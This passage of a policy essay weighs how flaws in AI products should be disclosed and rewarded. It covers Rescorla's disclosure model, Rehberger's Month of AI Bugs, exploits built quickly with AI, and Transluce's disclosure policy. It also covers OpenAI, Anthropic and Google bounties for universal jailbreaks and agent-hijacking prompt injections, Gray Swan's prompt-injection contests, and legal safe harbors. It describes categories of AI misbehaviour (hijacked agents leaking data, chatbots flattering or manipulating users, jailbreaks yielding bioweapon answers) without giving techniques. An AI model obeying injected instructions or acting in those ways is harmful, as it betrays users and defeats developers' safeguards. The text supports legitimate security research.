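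Still, most of the flaws in both studies had no known second finder. That weakens Schneier's claim that attackers learn little from publication, at least for flaws that take skill to find. But Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before the flaw becomes public or disappears. If a skilled attacker already knows about the flaw, keeping it secret could let the attacks continue for years.

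### Whether repairs use up the supply of flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, circulated in 2004 and published in 2005, Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws and disclosing them helps at all. He asked what a researcher who is the first to find a flaw should do. Disclosing it alerts attackers, who can then exploit it against anyone slow to install the patch. Staying quiet does no harm unless somebody else finds the flaw. An attacker who finds it can exploit it secretly until it becomes public, and then the same public exploitation follows as if the researcher had disclosed it.

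Even on the pessimistic assumption that every second finder is an attacker, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance of rediscovery, C_priv is the cost of secret exploitation, and C_pub is the cost of public exploitation. C_priv would have to be about 3.6 times C_pub at the Android rediscovery rate of 21.9%, and about 16 times C_pub at RAND's yearly rate. Rediscovery is more likely over a product's whole life than over one year, and at RAND's 14-year figure of 40%, 1.5 times C_pub would be enough. But Rescorla expected secret exploitation to cost less than public exploitation, because fewer attackers take part in it.

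The usual reply is that each repair leaves attackers one fewer flaw to find. This helps only if the supply is small enough to run down, in which case people should find fewer flaws as a product ages. In one standard model, they find flaws at the rate

N × b × e^(−bt)

where N is the total number of flaws, b is how fast people find them, and t is time. With 100 flaws and b equal to 0.5 a year, they find flaws at a rate of 50 a year at first, but only about 18 a year after two years. Rescorla's data did not let him rule out that the rate stayed constant over long periods. If it does, the supply is practically endless. Each repair then makes hardly any difference to an attacker looking for a way in, and a second finder is unlikely to come across the same flaw.

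Critics doubted that flaws turn up so randomly. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon said that in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Andy Ozment then checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8% of the vulnerabilities had more than one credited finder, according to Herr and colleagues.

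Rescorla's argument has two limits as a case against publicity. He assumed that a patch comes out at the same time as the disclosure, so his objection applies just as much to a private report that leads to a published patch. He also left out pressure on vendors, because he knew of no good data showing that such pressure worked.

The argument against publishing flaws is weaker for hosted AI systems. Public exploitation was harmful in his model largely because many people left their machines unpatched for months. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change it for all users at once, so publishing a flaw after the repair should do little harm. Publishing it before the repair still carries the full risk. If people have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, the developer cannot repair those copies.

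### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published flaws in AI products almost daily on his blog, Embrace the Red. Most were in coding assistants and other agents that can act on a user's computer or accounts. He explained in *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws after private reports. He also wanted to draw attention to unresponsive vendors, and called on the industry to assess and fix flaws faster.

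Embrace the Red's closing post, *Wrap Up*, lists 29 entries. Four concern the coding tool Windsurf. Amp Code, Devin AI, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer have three each, and the rest cover other products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. Two of the Amp Code entries are marked as fixed in their titles. Two other titles, one about Claude Code and one about GitHub Copilot, include CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalog.

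Neither the announcement nor the closing list gives the number of private reports, the number of fixes, or the time vendors took. Readers can't count the fixes from the titles either, because Rehberger may not have mentioned every fix in a title. His word "many" is the only overall measure in either post of how well private reporting had worked.

Even exact counts would not show whether publicity caused the repairs. A vendor that fixed a flaw in July might have done so because Rehberger reported it, because it expected him to publish, or because its engineers were already working on the problem. A fair test would compare similar flaws, some reported with a deadline and some without. The series did, however, warn users of products with unrepaired flaws, which private reports would not have done. Some AI vendors reject reports of this kind altogether, and someone whose report is rejected has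 little to lose by publishing.

### Deadlines when AI does the searching

A 90-day deadline makes sense if the finder is probably the only outsider who knows about the flaw, and if attackers will need time to work out the flaw once a patch appears. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that AI has made both assumptions false. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts that when he reported a critical flaw in an online store in April 2026, he learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Only one of the 2,679 flaws that Herr and colleagues studied had that many reports. Anand asked how many others had found the store's flaw and kept quiet.

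In another case, he used a language model to build a working exploit from published patches in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced engineers days. He also describes a failed embargo, which is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had arranged five days of secrecy so that Linux distributors could prepare their patches together, but within hours other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

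Anand picked these cases to make his point, so they don't show how often embargoes fail. He wants researchers to set much shorter deadlines and vendors to treat critical reports as emergencies.

Some open-source developers have considered going further and making reports public on arrival. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley (2026) wrote that the projects he works with keep reports secret for at most 90 days. There are now so many reports that people break embargoes by accident, and developers paste secret details into public AI services to get help with the repairs. Making reports public immediately would let more of the community help. Schneier assumes a vendor that could repair the flaw but doesn't want to spend the money, while Stanley's developers want to repair the flaws but have too few people to do it.

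Colleagues gave Stanley several reasons to keep embargoes. Some AI companies promise not to let details leak between business customers. New information takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than any of the projects' embargoes. Searching with AI is also still slow and expensive, so others may not be able to repeat a discovery easily. Stanley decided to keep advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes. Another participant, Lucas Holt, asked that anyone who goes public at least include a possible patch.

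Withholding the details of a flaw may no longer protect users much. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Schneier quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was. Earlier research that Rescorla cited found relatively few attacks when only a description was public, and far more once attack tools became available. If an AI agent can build the tool from a description, withholding the attack code helps much less, and Project Zero's practice of naming affected products early becomes riskier.

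Deadlines also put much less pressure on vendors who expect finders to let them pass. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined a public list that Anthropic opened in May for flaws found by its Claude models. More than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy, and the company had published no updates.

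### How soon attackers use a published flaw

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 give some support to the worry that attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner. The median time between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation fell to 80 days, from 120 in 2025. But The Next Web reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at about 200 compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

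Attackers also exploited only a small share of the flaws that researchers published. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited grew by 10%, to 495. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI and confirmed that 14 of them (1.3%) had been exploited, about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity cautioned that evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication, and that the main AI tools for finding bugs arrived only in April and May.

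Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports much faster exploitation. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated minus seven days, which means attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

VulnCheck counts from the day the flaw enters the public catalog and reports the median. Mandiant counts from the patch and reports the mean, so a few flaws that attackers used long before a patch can lower Mandiant's figure a lot.

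Mandiant's figure supports Schneier's claim that attackers often know first, but only for flaws they went on to use. VulnCheck's figures suggest that most published flaws never lead to a known attack, so publishing a typical one may do little harm. Publication is most dangerous when attackers would want the flaw but have not yet found it, and neither company's figures show how common such flaws are. The figures also show little about jailbreaks or bad advice from chatbots, because vulnerability catalogs mainly record security holes.

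### Different rules for different flaws

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has adopted a compromise. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. This includes universal jailbreaks and a few other severe safeguard failures, such as those related to biological weapons. Transluce will generally tell the developer about such a flaw before telling the public. If the system is already publicly available, Transluce will usually publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to extend this and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the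 same flaw.

For behavioral flaws such as flattering users, manipulating them or responding harmfully to people with mental health problems, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period before publication, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to distressed users, for example, publishing the flaw could help people choose a safer product without helping attackers.

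The policy also uses the threat that Schneier thought essential. Transluce may refuse advance notice to developers that offer researchers no safe harbor or have repeatedly retaliated against them. But it may withhold details that would mainly help malicious users, especially when nobody can patch the system.

The hardest cases for this policy are dangerous flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which may include some forms of prompt injection. Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a fix is feasible, so these flaws fall outside the category that normally gets advance notice, however much harm they could do. Transluce can still warn the developer or withhold details, but it has to decide case by case. A 60-day wait would not help much if the developer has no fix to make, and publishing the details would help attackers for as long as the flaw lasts. Transluce could instead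 warn users about the flaw without explaining how to exploit it, but that protects them only if attackers cannot work out the method from the warning.

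## The case for paying for private reports

A bug bounty rewards people for finding flaws without requiring them to harm anyone or alert attackers. Its supporters agree with the market theorists that few people will search for long without some reward, but they think the developer should pay it, rather than the people harmed by the flaw.

### What the money buys

In the invented example of the shop's chatbot, the owner lost £7,000 when he had to notice the flaw himself, and £10,400 when somebody posted the trick on the second day. If a customer reports it privately that day, the flaw stays open for only seven days and the loss is £1,400. Paying that customer any bounty below £5,600 would cost the owner less in total than having to notice the flaw himself.

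However, the bounty is wasted on a customer who would have told the owner about the flaw for free. Its value depends on how many flaws it uncovers that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

A good report also saves the developer work. Without one, an owner who finds money missing from his accounts has to work out which conversation caused the loss, and why. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports. The company says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate a bug, see when attackers could use it and judge how much damage it could do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data, asks for even more. On the blog where he published *Scrutinize our assessments*, he advises people to send code that triggers the flaw, a possible patch and the earliest version affected.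 Developers need the triggering code to test the repair, he writes, so they have to produce it themselves if the report doesn't include it.

A developer can also offer to pay for reports of flaws that would never cost it money, such as a jailbreak that endangers strangers.

The main weakness of bounties, compared with exploitation, is that the developer sets the price and decides whether a report deserves it. A bounty hunter may work for weeks and then learn that the developer considers the flaw minor, or that someone else reported it first.

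### When Google tripled its top reward

The best evidence on what higher rewards bring in comes from Google's main bounty program, which covers most of its online products. In July 2024, the company raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, after leaving its rewards largely unchanged since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this increase using Google's internal records. Its authors all had positions at Google.

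The main study covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The comparison group was 367 vulnerabilities from two other Google programs that kept their old reward lists. The main study stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools and higher rewards at other companies changed bug hunting the following year.

The researchers measured the response as an elasticity of supply:

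elasticity = percentage change in bugs per month / percentage change in average payment per bug

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs. Below 1, the number of bugs grows more slowly than the payment.

Wang and colleagues picked out valuable bugs in three ways: by the importance of the affected product (the tier), by how bad the attack is (the severity), and by whether Google's reviewers thought the report exceptional (the merit label).

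| Type of bug | Change in bugs per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High severity and above | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Highest-impact tier | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Other figures in the study imply the two approximate percentages in the last row. Hunters found about one top-tier bug every three months before the increase and about ten every three months afterward. The interval for high-merit reports is wide because the starting number is so small that a few bugs more or less would change the elasticity a lot. It includes values well below 1, so the study does not establish that these reports grew faster than the payments.

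The elasticities also mix the effect of higher prices with a change in the kind of bugs reported, because average payments rise both when Google raises its prices and when hunters send in better bugs. In the two programs with unchanged reward lists, the average payment still went up by 76%.

Higher rewards also go to people who would have reported their bugs at the old price. Multiplying the monthly number of bugs by the average payment gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the increase and $202,000 after. Google received about 13 more bugs a month for the extra $148,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Some of that money bought more valuable bugs rather than additional ones, and $11,500 is cheap if it prevents a serious breach. But a developer that mainly wants more ordinary reports would get little for its money.

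### What the higher reward caused

The rise of 13 bugs a month comes from comparing averages, and reports might have been increasing anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted separate trends to the months before and after July 2024, and estimated a jump of about ten bugs a month between the two trends at that point. The 95% interval ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28, so the increase in rewards may have had no effect on the total.

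The total is also hard to interpret because Google Cloud got a separate bounty program in October 2024, with similar rewards, and the announcement alone could have attracted hunters. When the researchers removed Cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the main program's bugs, the overall increase disappeared. A large grant to some of the best hunters that December may have contributed to this by drawing them away from their usual work.

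The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Top-tier bugs rose by an estimated 2.3 a month, an increase that would be unlikely if the reward had made no difference. Top-tier and high-merit bugs still increased when the researchers excluded Cloud from the analysis, while the comparison programs showed no significant change in any type of bug. Another event in July 2024 could have caused the increase, but Wang and colleagues knew of no major change at competing programs.

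Much of the gain in valuable bugs came from hunters who had taken part before. They seem to have switched their attention to these bugs, because the share of bugs in Google's middle tier fell by about half. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group was far more productive than earlier newcomers. None of that group had moved from Google's other programs.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals from people who come across a bug while using a product. These users need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more does not lead them to find more bugs. Professionals can choose where to search and how hard, so a higher reward changes what they do. A customer who happens to discover that a chatbot gives discounts too easily is probably an accidental finder, while someone who spends months looking for ways to hijack AI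 agents is probably a professional.

The study does not establish whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs. It also cannot show how long the gain lasts. Top-tier and high-merit finds seemed to decline later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones. If the productive newcomers had previously searched other companies' products, part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies.

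### Why hunters move on

Bounty programs compete for the same people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations. Most programs received a burst of reports in their first weeks. After that, the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a program receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many per week after a year.

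Someone who keeps searching the same program faces falling odds. Maillart and colleagues found that the chance of reaching a kth bug fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while the hunter's total reward by that point grew as k^1.40. They multiplied the two to get the expected payoff:

k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45

By the tenth bug, the expected payoff is about 35% of what it was for the first. For a hunter who searches across all the programs, the same calculation gives k^0.19, so the expected payoff at the tenth bug is about 55% higher than at the first. These payoffs don't account for the time hunters spent searching, because the researchers had no data on it. Even so, they give hunters a clear reason to switch programs. In the simplest version of the researchers' statistical model, each new program that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program.

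The researchers think this happens because each person has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs those can reveal in a piece of software, and then finds few more. They therefore advise companies to recruit new hunters rather than try harder to keep successful ones. They also suggest drawing attention to major updates, when there are new bugs to find.

The data end in February 2016 and concern ordinary software. If AI hunters behave the same way, a new model or feature should attract a fresh burst of searching, and a bounty on an old one should gradually bring in fewer reports. OpenAI seems to be planning for this, since Pogorelec reports that it will run short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features. But it has also introduced a five-level loyalty program, which rewards the people whom Maillart and colleagues would expect to run out of ideas.

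### What hunters value besides money

Rewards were still the most important benefit to the hunters surveyed by Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. The researchers first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 about their reasons. From the ratings they estimated a worth for each factor, such that

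chance that a hunter prefers A to B = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

Money ranked first among the benefits of bug hunting, with a worth of 0.191, but learning was close behind at 0.170, so a typical hunter would rate money above learning only 53% of the time. Enjoyment came third at 0.140, and legal safe harbor fourth at 0.118. Free merchandise had a worth of 0.013, so a typical hunter would rate money above it 94% of the time. Reputation also ranked low, although earlier researchers had thought it mattered a great deal.

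When bug hunters chose between programs, they cared most about scope, meaning which products they could test and which kinds of bug the company would accept. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. Some chose programs that paid little or nothing because they expected less competition or bugs that were easier to find. A high maximum reward may therefore attract few hunters if the rules exclude most of the bugs they are likely to find.

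Their worst complaint was slow or missing replies, closely followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lower payment than expected. A company could fix much of this by hiring enough people to answer reports, without paying more for each one.

These answers come from people who were already hunting for bugs. Many had been credited with a public bug report, and 90 of the 115 people who gave their bounty income in the larger survey earned less than $30,000 a year from bounties. The survey provides little evidence about people who gave up, or about those who found a flaw and decided to exploit it.

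### What AI companies pay for

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it paid up to $20,000 for security bugs and asked people to report problems with the model's behavior through a separate form. OpenAI explained that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that the company later raised the maximum for security bugs to $100,000.

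In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again. Pogorelec writes that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical bugs more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical bug in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones can still earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses.

OpenAI also now pays for reports of some problems that it originally excluded. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account bans. It excludes general jailbreaks. The top payment is $7,500, according to Quinn, a writer for the news site DIGIT.

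OpenAI has a private program for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In July 2026, it made the program permanent and doubled its reward, from $25,000 to $50,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biological safety test (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a confidentiality agreement. The company may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

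Anthropic similarly offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets its model to answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's top reward for this kind of work was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, when a round lasted only about a week. The post also describes a Google bounty that pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws such as agents that take harmful actions or leak private data.

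| Program | Main targets | Top payment | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Vulnerabilities in its software | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI safety | Prompt injection and harmful actions by agents | $7,500 | Open to the public, through an application |
| OpenAI biological risk | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Approved applicants, under a confidentiality agreement |
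| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | $35,000 | Approved or invited hunters, under a confidentiality agreement |

The two rewards for universal jailbreaks show that a bounty can cover flaws that would harm strangers. But the prices also depend on what worries each developer. A prompt injection that steals a user's data earns at most $7,500 under OpenAI's safety program, less than a sixth of the reward for a universal jailbreak. An attacker who could empty many users' accounts might value the same prompt injection far more.

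OpenAI also requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, which spares its staff from investigating single bad outputs. The forum post calls this threshold far too high, since some flaws can do great damage even if they work only once. An attack that succeeds one time in 20 would fall below that threshold, but an attacker who tried it on 10,000 agents would hijack about 500 of them.

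Few counts of payments have been published. According to the forum post, which predates the July increase, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people knew about the program or that the company was rejecting too many reports. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected and why. The period the count covers is also uncertain, because the post dates the program to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it.

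Google's experience suggests that the $50,000 reward may work better than these small payments. Finding a universal jailbreak takes skill and persistence, and the hunters who responded to more money in the Google study were skilled. But the private programs also limit who can try. The British customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount, for example, would probably not have passed the application. The forum post includes a request for an easier way in for people without a track record.

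### Contests with prizes

Prize contests let far more people attempt attacks, and reward those who succeed. The best known for AI is the Arena, an online platform run by the security company Gray Swan, where contestants compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. This exploitation is invited, and it has no victims because the attacks take place in simulated environments.

Gray Swan opened the Arena in September 2024, and its chat channel grew to about 15,000 members. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, recalls that contestants in the first competition often broke openly available Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but he recalls that skilled contestants usually broke them within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer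 from Melbourne, whom a bounty that selected people by their security experience might have excluded.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest competition so far, offering $300,000 for prompt injections against AI agents. New scenarios came out every week until November 2. A person had to direct each agent under test, and Gray Swan banned anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent. Before the contest, the company tried to break out of the simulated environments itself, and it monitored the agents while the contest ran.

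Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes together. This may ease a problem Leach and Madhavan found among stock dealers, who have little reason to pay for information that their rivals will also learn. If all the sponsors get the results, each buys the information for a fraction of its cost.

Contests last a few weeks and reveal only flaws that appear in the scenarios built for them. An agent in a real company may have access to tools and data that no scenario includes. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models, and that the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged. The new Arena offers training and easier challenges for beginners.

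### When reports are cheap to write

Skilled testers may be scarce, but many people can use an AI model to write bounty reports. Someone has to check every report, and a bounty encourages people to send in anything that might pay. Suppose that checking a report takes two hours and that one in five describes a real flaw. Finding each real flaw then takes ten hours of checking. If AI-written reports reduce the proportion to one in 20, it takes 40 hours, even if the developer never pays for a false report.

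GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, responded by paying strangers less for reporting bugs. Until July 2026, it paid from $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical bug, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It then split its program in two (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward |
|---|---|---|
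| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A hunter can qualify for GitHub's VIP program with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity bugs. Hunters without a good record on HackerOne can submit at most four reports while they build that record. GitHub also replaced its reward ranges with fixed amounts because the ranges left hunters unsure what they would earn, one of the complaints Akgul and colleagues heard.

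The Google study supports GitHub's decision to concentrate money on proven hunters, since those hunters did much of the extra work on valuable bugs. Maillart and colleagues would worry about the newcomers. If newcomers find bugs that regulars miss, a company risks losing those reports when it offers newcomers a third of what it pays regulars for the same critical bug.

Google went further with its bounty for open-source software, one of the two comparison programs in the study by Wang and colleagues. It stopped accepting most new vulnerability reports after October 1, 2026, because reviewers could not keep up with automated submissions. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reports that the company found the "vast majority" of these submissions to be invalid. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, where one flaw can spread to many other programs.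 It plans to announce the bounty's future in early 2027.

The curl developers stopped paying for reports. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program, which began in 2019, would close on January 31. He hoped this would reduce what he called "terror reporting". Six weeks later, in *Daniel's week* (2026), he wrote that plenty of reports were still coming in and that nobody had questioned the lack of a reward since the project made it clear. Junk reports might have become less common, but he thought it was too early to judge.

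By autumn, curl was receiving even more reports. On his blog, Stenberg describes an "avalanche" that has left the project's main developers close to their limit. Many reports concern strange combinations of settings that an AI model tried but real users are unlikely to choose. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. It keeps only serious flaws private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor ones.

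Reports kept coming after curl ended its bounty, although there might have been even more if the bounty had continued. AI has made it much easier to search ordinary code for flaws, so people need less of a reward to do it. Curl is now limited by the time available to check reports and fix flaws, and a bounty for finding more flaws doesn't add to that time.

Some unpaid reports are also very good. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic privately reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which she had found with the company's new scanner for open-source software. She included a complete working setup for reproducing it. Curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Tong's employer had its own reasons to pay for the search, and most hunters don't have an employer like that.

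## The case for protecting researchers but not exploiters

Many people look for flaws without expecting a bounty. Academics do it to publish, journalists to report, and others out of curiosity. A developer can stop them by closing their accounts or threatening to sue. Supporters of safe harbors want to remove those threats for people who test in good faith, but keep them for anyone who takes money or causes harm.

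If protecting researchers but not exploiters works, developers notice flaws sooner and nobody suffers extra harm in the meantime, because people who want the protection are not allowed to exploit the flaws they find. It also costs developers much less than a bounty. The main difficulty is deciding who deserves protection.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Shayne Longpre, the lead author, later worked on the FLARE-AI reporting form.

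Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the testing as authorized under anti-hacking law, give up any claim under copyright law, and waive the parts of its own terms that forbid the testing. If a third party sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

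That does not help a researcher whose account the company closes. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would also make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests. If it suspended a researcher by mistake, she could appeal through an open process and get her account back.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the company from being the only judge. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own keys, which the company could trace. The institution would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of go-between for researchers studying Meta's social media data. A company that refuses to share control over access could instead let independent reviewers examine suspensions afterward.

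In return, researchers would test only the systems the company has put in scope. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid invading anyone's privacy, disrupting the service, destroying data or making the product worse for users. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it at once and delete her copies.

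Both promises would cover any flaw, including outputs that the company's usage policy bans. Most company safe harbors in early 2024 covered only traditional security problems, such as ways to break into someone's account. They did not protect a person who showed that a chatbot would write hate speech.

### How much research the threats prevent

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe one case openly, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney banned him repeatedly without warning and kept hundreds of dollars in subscription fees he had paid.

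The evidence that people avoid research out of fear comes from the authors' experience and informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers delayed their work or showed the results only to close contacts. Others studied milder attacks, although the more dangerous ones mattered more. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking the loss of an account.

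Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up on the research, so it may understate the problem. But the people who chose the examples wanted more protection for researchers, and they note that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

Bug hunters seem to value legal protection but not to rank it first. Scores from Akgul and colleagues' survey imply that a typical hunter would rate money above safe harbor about 62% of the time. Neither the survey nor the 2024 proposal measures how many more flaws are revealed when a developer adopts a safe harbor. The case for a safe harbor rests mainly on the small burden it places on developers and on a plausible guess about how researchers behave.

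### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American anti-hacking law, allows prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Congress wrote it long before anyone could bypass a computer's safeguards by chatting with it. It is unclear whether the law applies to jailbreakers, since they usually have valid accounts and use the chat interface the company provides.

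Prosecutors have had instructions to leave researchers alone since May 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, they should not bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The department's definition of good faith has three parts:

- The person accesses the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw.
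- The person works in a way designed to avoid harming anyone.
- The person uses the resulting information primarily to promote security or safety.

This definition has become standard. Longpre and colleagues extended it from security to other unwanted behavior by AI systems, and the bounty platform HackerOne uses nearly the same words.

The policy has large gaps. It doesn't affect private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so developers can still sue researchers. It also may not cover much AI research. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra note in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that people also test AI for discrimination, inaccuracy and fake intimate images, which a prosecutor might not regard as security problems.

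A company can give up its own right to sue researchers, but it cannot protect them from criminal prosecution. In some places, generating certain kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, provide legal protection for people who test whether a model will produce illegal material.

### Copyright law

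Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, so it can apply to people who test software for flaws. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption, but the Librarian refused AI researchers' request for their own in the round that ended in October 2024.

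The reasons were better for researchers than the refusal itself. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), the Office examined three barriers that researchers said they had to get around:

- **Account bans.** A banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with valid credentials. Most of the district courts that have considered the question found that this is not circumvention.
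- **Rate limits**, which cap how quickly a user can send requests. Researchers who slow down and try again are complying with the limit, and OpenAI itself explains how to do this.
- **Guardrails** that make a model refuse. The system processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt, so the researcher has not decrypted or disabled anything.

The Office concluded that the researchers probably weren't breaking this law and so didn't need an exemption from it. It worried that an exemption could backfire by implying that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. It also had reservations about authorizing tests on other companies' servers, since somebody has to pay for the expensive computing that a large model requires.

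The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Office must consult, disagreed in part. It thought a researcher would be circumventing a protection if he used a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives it. It also believed academics who said the law discouraged their work, but the Office wanted specific examples of abandoned research and found none in the paper by Longpre and colleagues.

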